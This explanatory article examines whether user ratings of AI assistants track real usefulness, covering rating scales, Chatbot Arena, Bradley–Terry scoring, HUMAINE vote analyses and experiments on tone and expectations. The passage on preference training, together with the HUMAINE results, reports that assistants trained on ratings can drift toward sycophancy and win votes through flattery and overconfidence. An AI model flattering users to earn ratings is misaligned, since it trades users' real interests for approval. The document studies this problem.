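# User ratings of AI assistants as likeable, engaging and helpful, and whether they track actual usefulness

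## How people rate an AI assistant, and what the ratings are meant to show

A user rating of an AI assistant is a person's verdict on software such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, usually given soon after using it. People give ratings by moving a slider, marking how much they agree with a statement, pressing a thumbs-up button or choosing between two answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, write that providers watch ratings for signs that a new release has got worse, buyers choose from public rankings built on people's votes, and developers train new models on the ratings. All three groups treat a higher rating as a sign of a better assistant. Separate evidence is needed to show that people who use the better-rated assistant get more done, learn more or end up better off.

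Suppose a woman spends seven minutes telling an AI assistant that she is thinking of leaving her job. The assistant replies warmly, asks what she dislikes about the work and suggests that she talk to her manager before deciding. She then rates the assistant using three sliders, each scored from 0 to 100. She gives it 82 on the slider from "dislike" to "like", 75 on the one from "boring" to "engaging" and 70 on the one from "unhelpful" to "helpful".

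The sliders in this fictional example come from a real UK trial, run in the spring of 2025 and reported by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The 2,028 adults who signed up agreed to talk with an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and to rate it after each conversation. Some discussed personal matters such as health or career, and others discussed UK policy. Participants earned £12 an hour, with bonuses for completed weeks, and 78.6% of them attended every session. Ordinary users of a product don't have this incentive to give ratings.

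The woman's likeability rating of 82 is how much she liked the assistant. Her engagingness rating of 75 is how interesting she found it to talk to, not how long she talked. Her helpfulness rating of 70 is her own judgement of how helpful it was. She knows best whether she liked the assistant, but on Tuesday evening she cannot yet know how the talk with her manager will go, so her helpfulness rating is partly a forecast. Kirk and colleagues similarly treat liking and engagement as measures of pleasure, and helpfulness as a measure of how useful the assistant was.

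### Agreement scales

On Fridays, participants in the UK trial also rated statements about the past week, such as "I felt that the AI really understands me", on a Likert scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Unlike the slider ratings, these answers require participants to sum up five conversations from memory, and they leave out anyone who has dropped out by Friday.

Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009), in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*, compared agreement scales with pairs of opposed words like those on the sliders. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. A word pair gives them no statement to agree with, so it may reduce that bias without making the answers less reliable. However, using word pairs assumes that the two words are really opposites and mean much the same to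 everyone. As support, Bartneck and colleagues cite a correlation of −0.23 between ratings of how human-like and how machine-like something is. This is rather weak support, because the correlation should be near −1 if people saw the two words as opposite ends of one scale.

Bartneck and colleagues point out that people answer any questionnaire after the experience and may give the answer they think is socially acceptable. Both formats have this limit.

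### Where the three questions come from

All three questions predate today's assistants. The closest predecessor of the helpfulness slider is the satisfaction survey for spoken dialogue systems, the programs that answered callers' questions about, say, train times. In 1997 *PARADISE*, by Walker, Litman and colleagues, set out a way to evaluate these systems that measured satisfaction separately from task success. Its example is a caller who wants an evening train from Torino to Milano. Task success depends on whether the caller and the system end up with the right departure city, arrival city, part of the day and departure time. A separate measure counts the utterances the dialogue takes, or the number used to repair misunderstandings. Satisfaction comes from a survey in which callers say how far they agree with statements about the system.

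Walker and colleagues then combined success and cost into one figure:

Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Here κ is task success, corrected for matches expected by chance, and each cᵢ is a cost. N puts these measures on a common scale by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The weights α and wᵢ come from a regression, which finds the values that best predict callers' satisfaction from success and costs.

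In their worked example, with invented data for sixteen callers, system A has a mean success of 0.83 and system B 0.66. But A's callers need about 50 utterances, 27 of them repairs, while B's need about 28, with 10 repairs. Mean satisfaction is 2 for A and 3.5 for B, with individual ratings running from 1 to 6. The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, so B scores higher overall, though with so few callers the difference is not statistically significant. A system that gets more facts wrong can thus score higher because it annoys people less. Whether it is the better system depends on what a caller loses by turning up for the wrong train, which the formula leaves out. Walker and colleagues also concede that their success measure gives no credit to a system for suggesting the express over the slow train.

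The likeability question comes from research on robots. The pair "dislike" and "like" is the first item in the likeability part of the Godspeed questionnaires, which Bartneck and colleagues published so that engineers could evaluate their robots without a degree in psychology. HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) lists the other pairs as unfriendly/friendly, unkind/kind, unpleasant/pleasant and awful/nice, each rated from 1 to 5. The reasoning behind the scale was that an entertainment robot's performance has to be judged by its users' satisfaction, because it can't be measured by counting processed pieces, as a factory robot's can. Bartneck and colleagues took the word pairs from research on how people judge one another, and they assumed that people judge a robot as they judge a stranger, often within seconds.

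Bartneck and colleagues also checked that the five answers are consistent with one another, using Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 as answers to separate questions rise and fall together. Alpha was between 0.84 and 0.92, well above the usual minimum of 0.7. This means that people who choose "kind" tend to choose "nice" as well, but it is not evidence that a likeable robot is useful, and the researchers do not claim it is. They advise engineers to use the scores to compare robots, not as absolute values. By that advice, the 82 from Leeds means little without another score to compare it with.

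Ratings of engagingness developed for small-talk chatbots, which have no task to succeed at. Judges in ConvAI2, a 2018 chatbot contest, were asked "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" and answered on a scale from 1 to 4. *What makes a good conversation?*, a 2019 paper by See, Roller and colleagues, kept that wording and labelled it engagingness. For the study, crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, chatted with a bot for six turns and then answered eight questions about it. A separate question was "How interesting or boring did you find this conversation?"

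See and colleagues used "engaging" to mean enjoyable and treated "interesting" as the opposite of "boring". The slider in the UK trial runs from "boring" to "engaging", so it mixes the two qualities. Also in 2019, *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller) used a third meaning, measuring engagingness by asking "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" The people who answered had read two finished conversations side by side but had not talked to either chatbot. Studies that report "engagingness" may therefore have measured how much people enjoyed their own chat, how interesting they found it, or which chatbot readers guessed they would prefer to talk to.

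To choose the wording of their questions, Li and colleagues showed about twenty people per question a pair of conversations, one clearly better than the other, and kept the wording that produced the most agreement. The long-conversation question reached 87.5% agreement, against 82.5% for asking which speaker was "more engaging to talk to". For interestingness, the best wording reached 86.7%, while asking who was "more boring" reached only 69.6%. With about twenty answers per question, even that larger gap could be partly due to chance. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) reused the chosen wording exactly. Li and colleagues warned that agreement among raters does not guarantee that they understood the question as intended.

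### Choosing between two

Researchers moved to side-by-side comparison because rating scales could miss differences between chatbots. See and colleagues had adjusted their chatbots to use rarer, more specific words and expected people to find them more interesting. On the scale from 1 to 4, the scores barely differed, with the ordinary version averaging 2.96 and the most promising specific one 3.06. But when other crowdworkers were shown two conversations at a time and asked which chatbot was more interesting, the specific version won 84% of the comparisons. Another version, which had scored slightly below the ordinary one on the scale, at 2.90, won 56%.

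See and colleagues offer two explanations. People use a scale differently, so one person's "a little interesting" is another's "very interesting", and such subjective judgements are hard to calibrate. See and colleagues also suspect that the crowdworkers rated the task, which was to get acquainted with a stranger while playing an assigned character, rather than the chatbot. Li and colleagues add that the first system a person rates tends to anchor their later scores. Pairwise preferences, in which a person chooses the better of two responses or assistants, avoid much of this because the same person judges both at the same time. But they don't measure how strong the preference is, so an 84% win rate shows that most people prefer the same candidate, though they may prefer it only slightly.

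The best-known collection of such choices is Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can compare language models, the programs behind AI assistants. A visitor types a request and receives answers from two unnamed models. After continuing the conversation if they wish, the visitor picks a winner, declares a tie, or rates both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so reputation cannot sway it. By 2025 the site had collected over three million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

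The voters are visitors who choose to take part, and those who read both answers but leave without voting are not counted. Voters judge answers to their own requests, which may be real problems or riddles invented to test the assistant, and they vote after reading the answers but before using them. Some people vote many times, and the public log identifies voters only by a code derived from their network address. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, object to the reliance on anonymous volunteers, the shortness of many exchanges and the use of a single verdict to cover every quality.

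Their alternative, HUMAINE, recruited 23,404 paid participants in the US and the UK, spread across groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic and wrote at least three messages, each of which went to two unnamed models at the same time. The participant then picked a winner, or declared a tie, on five questions: how well the model did the task, its style, how smoothly it interacted, its trustworthiness, and which was better overall. This fixes the sampling and gives participants more evidence to judge from, but they still judge right after the conversation, and a paid participant with a free choice of topic may have little stake in the answer. Petrova and colleagues work at Prolific, the company that supplied the participants, so they have a commercial interest in arguing for paid samples.

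### From choices to scores

A pile of choices is not yet a ranking, because different people compared different pairs. Most leaderboards solve this with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also apply to sports teams. It gives each assistant a positive number p for its strength and assumes that the chance of A beating B is

P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

Leaderboards usually show strength on a scale borrowed from chess ratings, R = 400 · log₁₀(p) plus a constant. The same formula then becomes

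P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

Suppose assistant A wins 70 of 100 votes against assistant B, loses 20 and ties 10. A common practice, used for example in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), is to count a tie as half a win for each side, which makes the score 75 to 25. The odds are three to one, which puts A 400 · log₁₀(3), or about 191, points above B. If B then beats a third assistant, C, by 60 to 40, the odds are 1.5 to one and B leads C by about 70 points. Even if nobody has compared A with C, the model predicts that A leads C by 261 points. The odds multiply to 4.5 to one, so A should win about 82% of the time.

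If people later compare A with C and A wins only 70% of the votes, no set of scores fits all three results exactly, so software searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. *VisionArena* (2024), a collection of conversations about images, used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to do this.

The formula allows for only one kind of strength, and it pools all voters. Two assistants get equal scores if everyone is indifferent between them, but also if half the voters always choose one and half always choose the other. Petrova and colleagues therefore extend the model to adjust for each demographic group and to handle ties properly.

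Bradley–Terry scores are also purely relative. A high score means that people preferred an assistant to its rivals, but all of them could still be poor. The only Arena button that lets people give an absolute judgment is "both are bad", and the analysis in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* leaves those votes out.

Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change in that time. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1%. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner stayed flat. The same voters grew harsher over time, and the rise remained after controlling for the difficulty and language of the requests. The most natural reading is that people's standards rose as better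 models came out. If so, a fall in absolute ratings may reflect a change in the raters rather than the assistant. Chen and colleagues measured one button on one website, so applying their result to sliders and thumbs is an extrapolation. However, their explanation, that people judge things against what they are used to, would apply to those ratings too.

### Thumbs, and questions about coming back

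Many assistants show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, which users can press at any time to rate that reply. These ratings are cheap to collect, plentiful, and more closely tied to real use than ratings from paid trials or voting websites. Because rating is optional, they come from users who felt strongly enough to press a button.

Suppose, for example, that an assistant gives 1,000 replies and 900 of them satisfy the user. If 1% of satisfied users press thumbs-up and 5% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, the company receives nine thumbs up and five thumbs down. That is an approval rate of 64% for a product that satisfied users 90% of the time. If dissatisfied users tended to leave without rating while satisfied users stayed to rate, the approval rate would be too high instead. The company can't tell from the ratings alone which has happened. Ratings can still be useful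 for comparing two versions of a product, provided that satisfied and dissatisfied users are each as likely to rate one version as the other. A version that makes people feel warmly towards it might change how likely they are to rate it.

Other ratings cover the product as a whole. Satisfaction surveys for spoken dialogue systems already included a question about whether the person would use the system again (*Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, 2019). A related commercial measure is how likely users are to recommend the product. For *The User Experience of AI-Based Chat Software* (2025), Lewis and Sauro had 153 American users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rate this likelihood from 0 to 10. Firms use such answers to calculate a Net Promoter Score, the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 0 to 6. ChatGPT scored lowest at 39 and Claude highest at 43,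 a difference well within what chance could produce.

The same people also rated how far they agreed that the product was easy to use and that its features met their needs. Claude had the lowest combined score, 77.3 out of 100, and Gemini the highest, 84.5. There were only about fifty people per product, so the reversal may not mean much. It is more informative that users of all three products rated ease above usefulness, which suggests that people distinguish the two when asked about each separately.

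When people are asked whether they would use a product again or recommend it, they may already have seen some consequences of using it. Lewis and Sauro asked people to think back to their most recent experiences, so a user whom the assistant had misled a month earlier had a chance to find out. But such a survey misses people who gave up on the product, and they may be the ones the product served worst. People also don't always do what they intend. Someone may intend to return because the assistant solved the problem, because they enjoyed talking to it, or because it is already installed.

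### What actual usefulness is

Actual usefulness is benefit measured apart from the rating. It comes in several kinds, each with its own way of measuring:

- Task success: whether the person ends up with a correct result, such as working code or the right train.
- Time saved: how long the job takes with the assistant, compared with how long it takes without.
- Learning: what the person can do later, without the assistant, that they could not do before.
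- Decision quality: whether the person chose well given what they could have known, which is not quite the same as whether things turned out well, since good decisions can have bad luck.
- Well-being: changes in mood, anxiety, loneliness and the like over weeks or months.
- Later endorsement: whether the person, having seen the consequences, still thinks the help was good.

Some of these also rely on what people report about themselves. Kirk and colleagues, for instance, measured well-being before and after the month with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact. Unlike someone giving a rating, a person who answers a question about loneliness is not judging the assistant. Later endorsement is the borderline case, because the person is judging the assistant but with better information. The woman in Leeds could give it in the summer, after she had talked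 to her manager and either stayed or left.

Measuring any kind of benefit requires a comparison with what would have happened without the assistant. An assistant whose users solve 90% of their problems has done little for them if they would have solved 88% alone. Different kinds of benefit can also conflict. A student who lets the assistant write an essay finishes sooner but probably learns less, and a single helpfulness rating has to cover both effects.

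When someone talks to an assistant for company or to pass the time on a train, enjoyment is part of the benefit, and a likeability rating measures that part about as directly as possible. Problems arise when a company or researcher takes the same rating as a sign of some other benefit.

### Three ways in which ratings may track usefulness

That difficulty matters more because ratings are also used to train assistants. Preference training adjusts an assistant to produce responses that score highly with people or with a reward model, a second model trained on human judgements to stand in for them. If people give higher scores to answers that please them, training can push the assistant towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Reward models, like leaderboards, commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, but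 *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) warns that it is a less natural fit for reward models. A leaderboard repeatedly compares the same few dozen assistants, whereas a reward model has to score responses that nobody has ever compared.

The claim that ratings track usefulness can mean three different things. The first is that assistants with higher average ratings help their users more. Buyers who consult a leaderboard rely on this. The second is that, among conversations with one assistant, those rated higher helped users more. A company relies on this when it reads its worst-rated conversations to find failures. The third is that when a developer changes an assistant and its ratings go up, the assistant also helps users more. Preference training depends on this.

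The claim about assistants can be true even if the claim about design changes is false. The invented figures below compare three assistants, each with a plain version and a version that also praises the user.

| Assistant | Rating, plain | Tasks solved out of 100, plain | Rating, with praise | Tasks solved out of 100, with praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 60 | 50 | 66 | 47 |
| Birch | 70 | 65 | 76 | 62 |
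| Cedar | 80 | 80 | 86 | 77 |

Within each column, plain or praising, the ratings rank the assistants correctly by tasks solved, with Cedar highest on both measures and Ash lowest. Within each row, adding praise raised the rating by six points, but users solved three fewer tasks, perhaps because praise made them less inclined to check their work.

There is no paradox in this. The ratings in the table respond to two things, competence and praise, and the assistants differ only in competence while the design change alters only praise. With q for competence and s for praise (0 or 1), the figures follow

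Rating = q + 6s
Tasks solved = 1.5q − 40 − 3s

A comparison between assistants reflects the effect of q. A developer who tunes an assistant for higher ratings can raise q, which is hard, or s, which is easy.

The same equations show that the claim about assistants is less secure than the table suggests. The praising version of Birch has a rating of 76 and solves 62 tasks. A plain newcomer with a competence of 74 would have a rating of 74 and solve 71 tasks, so the better-rated assistant would be the less useful one. Ratings pick out the more useful assistant when the candidates differ a lot in competence, but a difference in manner can decide the order when they are nearly equal.

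Ratings can show which of two assistants is more useful without showing which conversations were more useful. A person with an easy question may get a perfect answer and rate it 95, though it saved them only two minutes. Someone else may struggle with the same assistant for an hour over a tax problem and rate it 60, though it helped them avoid a fine. Some people also give high marks to everything. These differences even out over many users if both assistants get a similar mix of people and problems, so the assistant with the higher average could still be the more useful one.

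Settling each claim also requires different evidence. A claim about assistants requires average ratings and measured benefit for a range of them. A claim about conversations requires a rating and an outcome from each of many conversations, which is the form of data Walker and colleagues used in their regression. A claim about design changes requires an experiment, since neither of these kinds of data is enough. Researchers have to alter one feature, randomly assign people to the altered and unaltered versions, and measure both the ratings and the benefit, as Kirk and colleagues did with the warmth of their assistant.

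## What a rating responds to besides the quality of the help

The woman who rated her assistant on three sliders may have reported the same overall opinion three times. Her expectations of the assistant, the tone and length of its replies, and the way she turned her impression into an answer to each question could all have changed her ratings, regardless of how good the help was.

### One impression, several answers

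A halo effect occurs when a person's overall impression influences their ratings of separate qualities. A user who enjoyed the conversation may rate the assistant as more helpful without giving its advice any more thought.

The largest body of evidence comes from HUMAINE, in which participants answer five questions about each pair of models. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers data up to June 2026, uses factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities behind answers that rise and fall together. One factor explained 65% of the variance across the five answers. Prolific concludes that the answers mostly reflect a participant's overall preference between the two models.

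In an earlier pilot, Petrova and colleagues had 514 Americans do six everyday tasks, such as planning a week's meals, each with a different model. Participants rated each model on 30 items, which the researchers expected to reflect five distinct qualities. But the estimated correlation between two of these qualities, task effectiveness and reasoning, was 1.006. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the ratings probably did not distinguish between the two.

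Other studies have also found that ratings of different qualities overlap. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), which analyses ratings of 776 conversations, ratings for response quality and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.79. Ratings for naturalness were somewhat more distinct, with a correlation of 0.63 with overall satisfaction. People who only read a conversation also seem to blend its qualities together. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), such readers judged chats with film-recommending systems, and their ratings for outcome, interaction and competence collapsed into one signal of general quality.

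These correlations do not prove a halo effect. An assistant that reasons well probably completes more tasks, so even a careful rater would give it similar marks for reasoning and task completion. A better test is to change one quality, keep the others the same and see whether their ratings change.

HUMAINE also contains evidence that the halo is incomplete. Prolific sorted 48,864 votes by how the answers to the four specific questions compared with the overall choice. In about 42% of votes, all four answers matched the overall choice, or three did and the fourth was a tie. In another 41%, people favoured the chosen model on some qualities and declared ties on the others. In the remaining 17%, they rated the rejected model better on at least one quality. Petrova and colleagues also found that participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, but on the overall winner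 only 10% of the time. Many people with a clear favourite were evidently willing to say that they saw no difference in trustworthiness. Asking about helpfulness separately therefore provides some additional information, though much less than the question's wording suggests.

### Predicting which answer people choose

The June 2026 data cover 51 models, 23,707 people in the UK and the US, and 50,769 votes in which the person named a winner. Prolific measured many features of each conversation, such as its length, hedging and flattery of the user, and had a language model score its quality. Prolific then tried to predict the winners from these features.

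The best predictions of which response a rater would prefer were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A method based mainly on the conversation's subject reached 59%. Asking a language model to read both responses and name the likely winner changed accuracy by about one percentage point, even when the model was also given the rater's past reasoning. Prediction was easy when one response was clearly better, and most errors came from close contests.

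It is unclear what decides those close contests. People may be responding to something real that the features miss, such as whether the advice fitted their situation, or they may be inconsistent. Prolific acknowledges that finding out would require showing the same people the same pairs twice, which it has not yet done. It also suggests that the 66% ceiling and the 65% factor are probably connected. This argument is weak because one figure is a share of the variation in ratings and the other is a share of correct guesses, with a floor of 50%, so there is no obvious reason for them to match.

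Asking people for their reasons may not help much either. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI responses, and in 200 trials researchers secretly swapped the chosen response for the rejected one. Some people who did not notice the swap justified the response they had rejected. Others also reported no swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they had kept some memory of it.

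Language models are no better at explaining people's choices. Prolific showed a language model the outcomes of votes, asked it to explain them, and turned its explanations into features such as "cites named sources". When these features were scored again with the outcomes hidden, adding them made predictions of the votes 1.4 points worse.

### Substance, flattery and length

Individual votes are hard to predict, but tens of thousands of them can show which features help an answer win. Prolific reports each feature's effect as an odds ratio, the factor that multiplies an answer's odds of winning when it leads on that feature by one standard deviation, roughly the typical gap between two answers. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, an odds ratio of 1.28 gives the leading answer odds of 1.28 to one, or about a 56% chance of winning (1.28 / 2.28).

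The table gives Prolific's odds ratios and the win rates that follow from them. "Substance" is a language model's score for how far the conversation achieved the user's goal.

| Feature | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Odds ratio, allowing for model strength | Win rate in an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

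People therefore reward both substance and flattery, but substance more. Engaging properly with the user (1.31, or 57%) and grounding the answer in the user's situation (1.21, or 55%) also helped, after allowing for model strength. Both effects remained when Prolific's analysts controlled for substance.

Sycophancy's effect on ratings barely depends on the quality of the answer. The correlation between sycophancy and substance was only 0.04, and controlling for substance left the effect unchanged. Experiments on personal advice, discussed later, test this more directly by varying how much the assistant agrees with the user.

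Prolific's main comparison is more favourable to the voters. Votes for a more effective answer that was neither longer nor more flattering outnumbered, by 2.49 to 1 (95% confidence interval 2.39 to 2.60), votes for a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering. The more effective answer therefore won about 71% of the votes in these two groups.

Many votes probably belong to neither group. Prolific reports that surface features decided 6.6% of contests in mid-2025, rising towards 9% in 2026. If these are the same votes it counts as wins on surface, the 2.5 to 1 ratio describes only about a quarter of all votes. Prolific attributes the rise to models becoming more alike in substance, so that surface differences settle more of the contests. That seems plausible, and it means the ratio may not last.

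Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, got top marks for helpfulness and completeness but ranked in the bottom half for preference. Prolific describes their answers as careful and clinical, and thinks people prefer a response that "feels alive".

### Why the pooled figure for sycophancy is too high

The pooled odds ratio of 1.33 mixes the effect of a flattering answer with the effect of the model that wrote it. Suppose a strong model beats a weak one 60% of the time, whatever its tone. If the strong model also flatters more, the more flattering answer will win 60% of their comparisons, even though flattery had no effect. Controlling for each model's strength removes this error by measuring only whether the more flattering response wins more often than expected for that pair of models.

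The adjustment lowers the odds ratio to 1.12. Odds ratios multiply, so the fair comparison is between their logarithms, which are 0.285 for the pooled figure and 0.113 for the adjusted one. About 40% of the apparent effect remains, which agrees with Prolific's statement that about 60% of it came from differences between models.

However, Prolific blames the inflation on weak models that happen to be sycophantic, which would lower the pooled figure, not raise it. If the weak model in the example were the flatterer, the flattering answer would win only 40% of the contests, and pooling would make flattery look harmful. The pooled figure can be too high only if the models that flatter more also tend to win for other reasons. That is hard to reconcile with Prolific's statement that the models leaning on flattery are already near the bottom of the ranking. Prolific's explanation therefore needs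 correcting, though the adjusted figure doesn't depend on it.

### A ranking adjusted for surface features

Prolific also built a "taste board", which ranks the 51 models after removing the estimated advantage from sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence. Its rank correlation with the ordinary ranking is 0.99, which still allows a typical shift of about two places among 51 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from fifth to tenth, and Claude Opus 4.7 rises from ninth to sixth.

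The rankings agree so closely partly because the surface effects are small. One standard deviation of extra flattery raises a model's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 53%, so two models would have to differ greatly in their average flattery for it to outweigh a real difference in strength. Rankings are also purely relative, so the order would not change if all 51 models became equally more flattering, which Prolific worries could happen if models are trained on such votes.

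HUMAINE therefore resembles the invented example of Ash, Birch and Cedar, in which praise raised every assistant's rating without changing their order. But the invented table also included tasks solved, and HUMAINE has no comparable measure. The correlation of 0.99 is between two rankings made from the same kind of votes.

The score for substance doesn't fill this gap, because a language model assigns it after reading the transcript. Under the scoring guide that Petrova and colleagues published for an earlier round, a conversation gets 4 out of 5 if it clearly accomplishes the user's stated goal and 5 if the assistant also offers something useful beyond the request. In that round, 92.6% of conversations got a 4 or a 5, but nobody checked later whether the advice had worked. Most people were looking for information, and health was the most common subject. If an assistant confidently gave someone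 the wrong advice about a medicine, the conversation could still get a 4 unless the scoring model spotted the mistake.

The results show that human voters and a language model often agree about which answer is better. This is evidence that the voters weren't choosing on charm alone. But both judged only the text, so a persuasive error could mislead them both.

Prolific also has a commercial interest in these results. Sinha (2025) writes in a company update that leading AI labs needed Prolific's experts to evaluate their models. A finding that ordinary people have good judgement helps this business. The finding that their votes reward flattery is less convenient, although Prolific presents its adjusted ranking as part of the remedy.

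### Length, confidence and warmth in medical answers

In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, published in July 2026, Huang, Cecil and colleagues looked more closely at how parents and other caregivers react to length and tone. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered 40 questions about children's infections, all vetted by medical experts, in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic. Each of the 191 US caregivers judged six answers, for a total of 1,146 evaluations.

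Before seeing any answers, the caregivers said how much eight qualities mattered to them. More than 80% gave accuracy and credibility high or very high importance, while nearly half gave empathy low or very low importance. They then rated each answer on the eight qualities and on overall satisfaction. The researchers estimated how much one extra point on each quality raised the odds of a higher satisfaction rating, with the other seven held constant:

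| Quality, as the caregiver saw it | Odds ratio for overall satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.53 |
| Thoroughness | 2.15 |
| Accuracy | 1.81 |
| Readability and style | 1.75 |
| Credibility | 1.52 |
| Empathy and warmth | 1.48 |
| Clarity | 1.45 |
| Comprehensiveness | 1.05 (not significant) |

Satisfaction was more strongly linked to usefulness than to accuracy. It was about as strongly linked to style and warmth, which the caregivers had placed low on their lists, as to accuracy and credibility. People may not know what sways them, or they may have been describing what ought to matter. The halo effect complicates the comparison, because each caregiver gave all nine ratings of an answer together, and a good overall impression could have raised them all.

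"Accuracy" here means only that an answer seemed correct to the caregivers. Huang and colleagues deliberately left out qualities that need medical training to judge, such as whether the advice follows clinical guidelines or could do harm. Even so, the caregivers agreed with one another more about accuracy than about any other quality. A likely reason is that most of them assumed fluent answers were correct. A high satisfaction rating in this study therefore doesn't show that the advice was safe.

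Excessive length was the most frequent complaint, appearing in 120 of 415 negative comments, but 116 complained of too little detail. Huang and colleagues found that people who asked for more detail often wanted something specific: what to do next, when to see a doctor, where the information came from or why they should follow it. This fits the HUMAINE result, in which longer answers were no more likely to win, though better ones were. The comments also suggest that complaints about length can be complaints about usefulness, since a parent with a sick child has to find the important sentence quickly.

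The effect of confidence on ratings is more troubling. In HUMAINE, answers that expressed about as much certainty as the evidence supported did slightly worse than competing answers (odds ratio 0.91, or a win rate of about 48%). The effect is small, but it runs against users' interests, because they have less reason to check a doubtful claim when it is stated firmly.

The caregivers' reactions to disclaimers suggest that people dislike only some kinds of caution. The caregivers often welcomed a reminder to consult a doctor when the answer concerned doses or serious symptoms. Some found the same reminder patronising when the question was simple, and one said that blanket disclaimers "reduce confidence in the advice". Some of the penalty for caution may therefore come from warnings that people don't need. Prolific's analysis, however, concerns hedging that its scoring model rated as appropriate.

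Warmth divided the caregivers more than any other quality. In the comments, 118 praised a warm and natural tone, 77 found an answer too cold and 37 found one too empathetic. Eighteen people rejected any show of empathy from an AI, some because it made them doubt the medical information. Like a pooled leaderboard score, an average warmth rating can hide this kind of split.

### The rater's own habits

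Some of the variation in ratings came from the caregivers rather than the assistant, because they differed considerably in how generous they were. Huang and colleagues estimate that a caregiver one standard deviation more generous than average had about twice the odds of giving a higher satisfaction rating as an average caregiver who gave the same marks on all eight qualities. That difference is nearly as large as the one associated with an extra point for thoroughness.

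Asking people to choose between two models avoids the problem that some people rate more generously than others, but people also differ in how they choose. In HUMAINE, people whose vote followed a certain pattern, such as picking the friendlier model despite its weaker answer, were on average 2.7 times as likely to repeat it as chance would predict. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of these differences in judging style.

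Demographic groups can still rank models differently. In the earlier round, Petrova and colleagues found that models moved an average of 2.8 places between age groups. Magistral, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55, and in the UK it fell from second to tenth. These shifts can occur even though demographics explain only a small share of the variation in votes. Age predicts very little about how any one person will vote, but a slight preference shared by thousands of voters can reorder models that are nearly tied.

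### Expressed personality

*Vibe Check* (2025) comes close to a proper test of the halo effect. In its experiment, 150 American adults had ten minutes to plan a day in New York with a travel assistant running on GPT-4o. The researchers randomly gave each person a version with low, medium or high levels of five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability.

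Northeastern Global News' *People prefer to talk to chatbots that share similar personality traits* quotes the three versions' answers to a question about cultural activities in Manhattan. All three suggested a Broadway show and the Museum of Modern Art. The low version named them and asked whether either was of interest. The medium version added a short description of each. The high version began, "Manhattan is like a cultural playground! How exciting!"

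People liked the medium version best. On a scale from 1 to 5, its median likeability rating was 4.8, compared with 4.0 for the low version and 4.3 for the high one. Its median intelligence rating was 4.6, compared with 4.0 for the other two. It also scored higher than the low version on enjoyment, trust, human-likeness and intention to use it, but its lead over the high version on those four measures could have been due to chance.

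These higher ratings did not come with more finished work. Of the 50 people in each group, 44 completed every part of the task with the low version, 41 with the medium and 45 with the high. These differences are too small to mean much, and there is no sign in them that the best-liked version was the most effective. Participants thought one version of the same model was more intelligent than the others, apparently because of its manner, which is consistent with a halo effect.

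The test is imperfect because nobody measured the quality of the itineraries, and a plan finished on time is not necessarily a good one. The low version also had instructions to be less conscientious, which could have affected the help as well as the tone. A stricter experiment would change only the wording and have independent judges compare the plans.

The news article's headline claim that people prefer chatbots like themselves has weaker support. People whose traits were closer to the assistant's gave it higher ratings, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.30. But most people's traits were closest to those of the medium version, which was also the most popular. When the researchers controlled for the version each person used, similarity added little, and only its contribution to trust was statistically significant (p = 0.049).

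More personality does not always raise ratings. Smit Desai, who led the research, told Northeastern Global News that "nobody likes a try-hard". A company that wants higher ratings has to find how much personality its users enjoy, but that amount is a poor guide to how much help they are getting.

### What people expect beforehand

People usually know an assistant's name and reputation before they use it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested how much this affects ratings by giving some people false information. Each of their 162 participants used one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Before using it, they read a page that introduced the model with a name, a release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of them. Another third read about a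 stronger model than the one they would use, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5. The rest read about a weaker one.

Participants then worked with the model on three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a job application message and inventing funny phrases from sets of initials. Before and after the tasks, they rated the model's usefulness and ease of use from 1 to 5 and its intelligence from 1 to 7.

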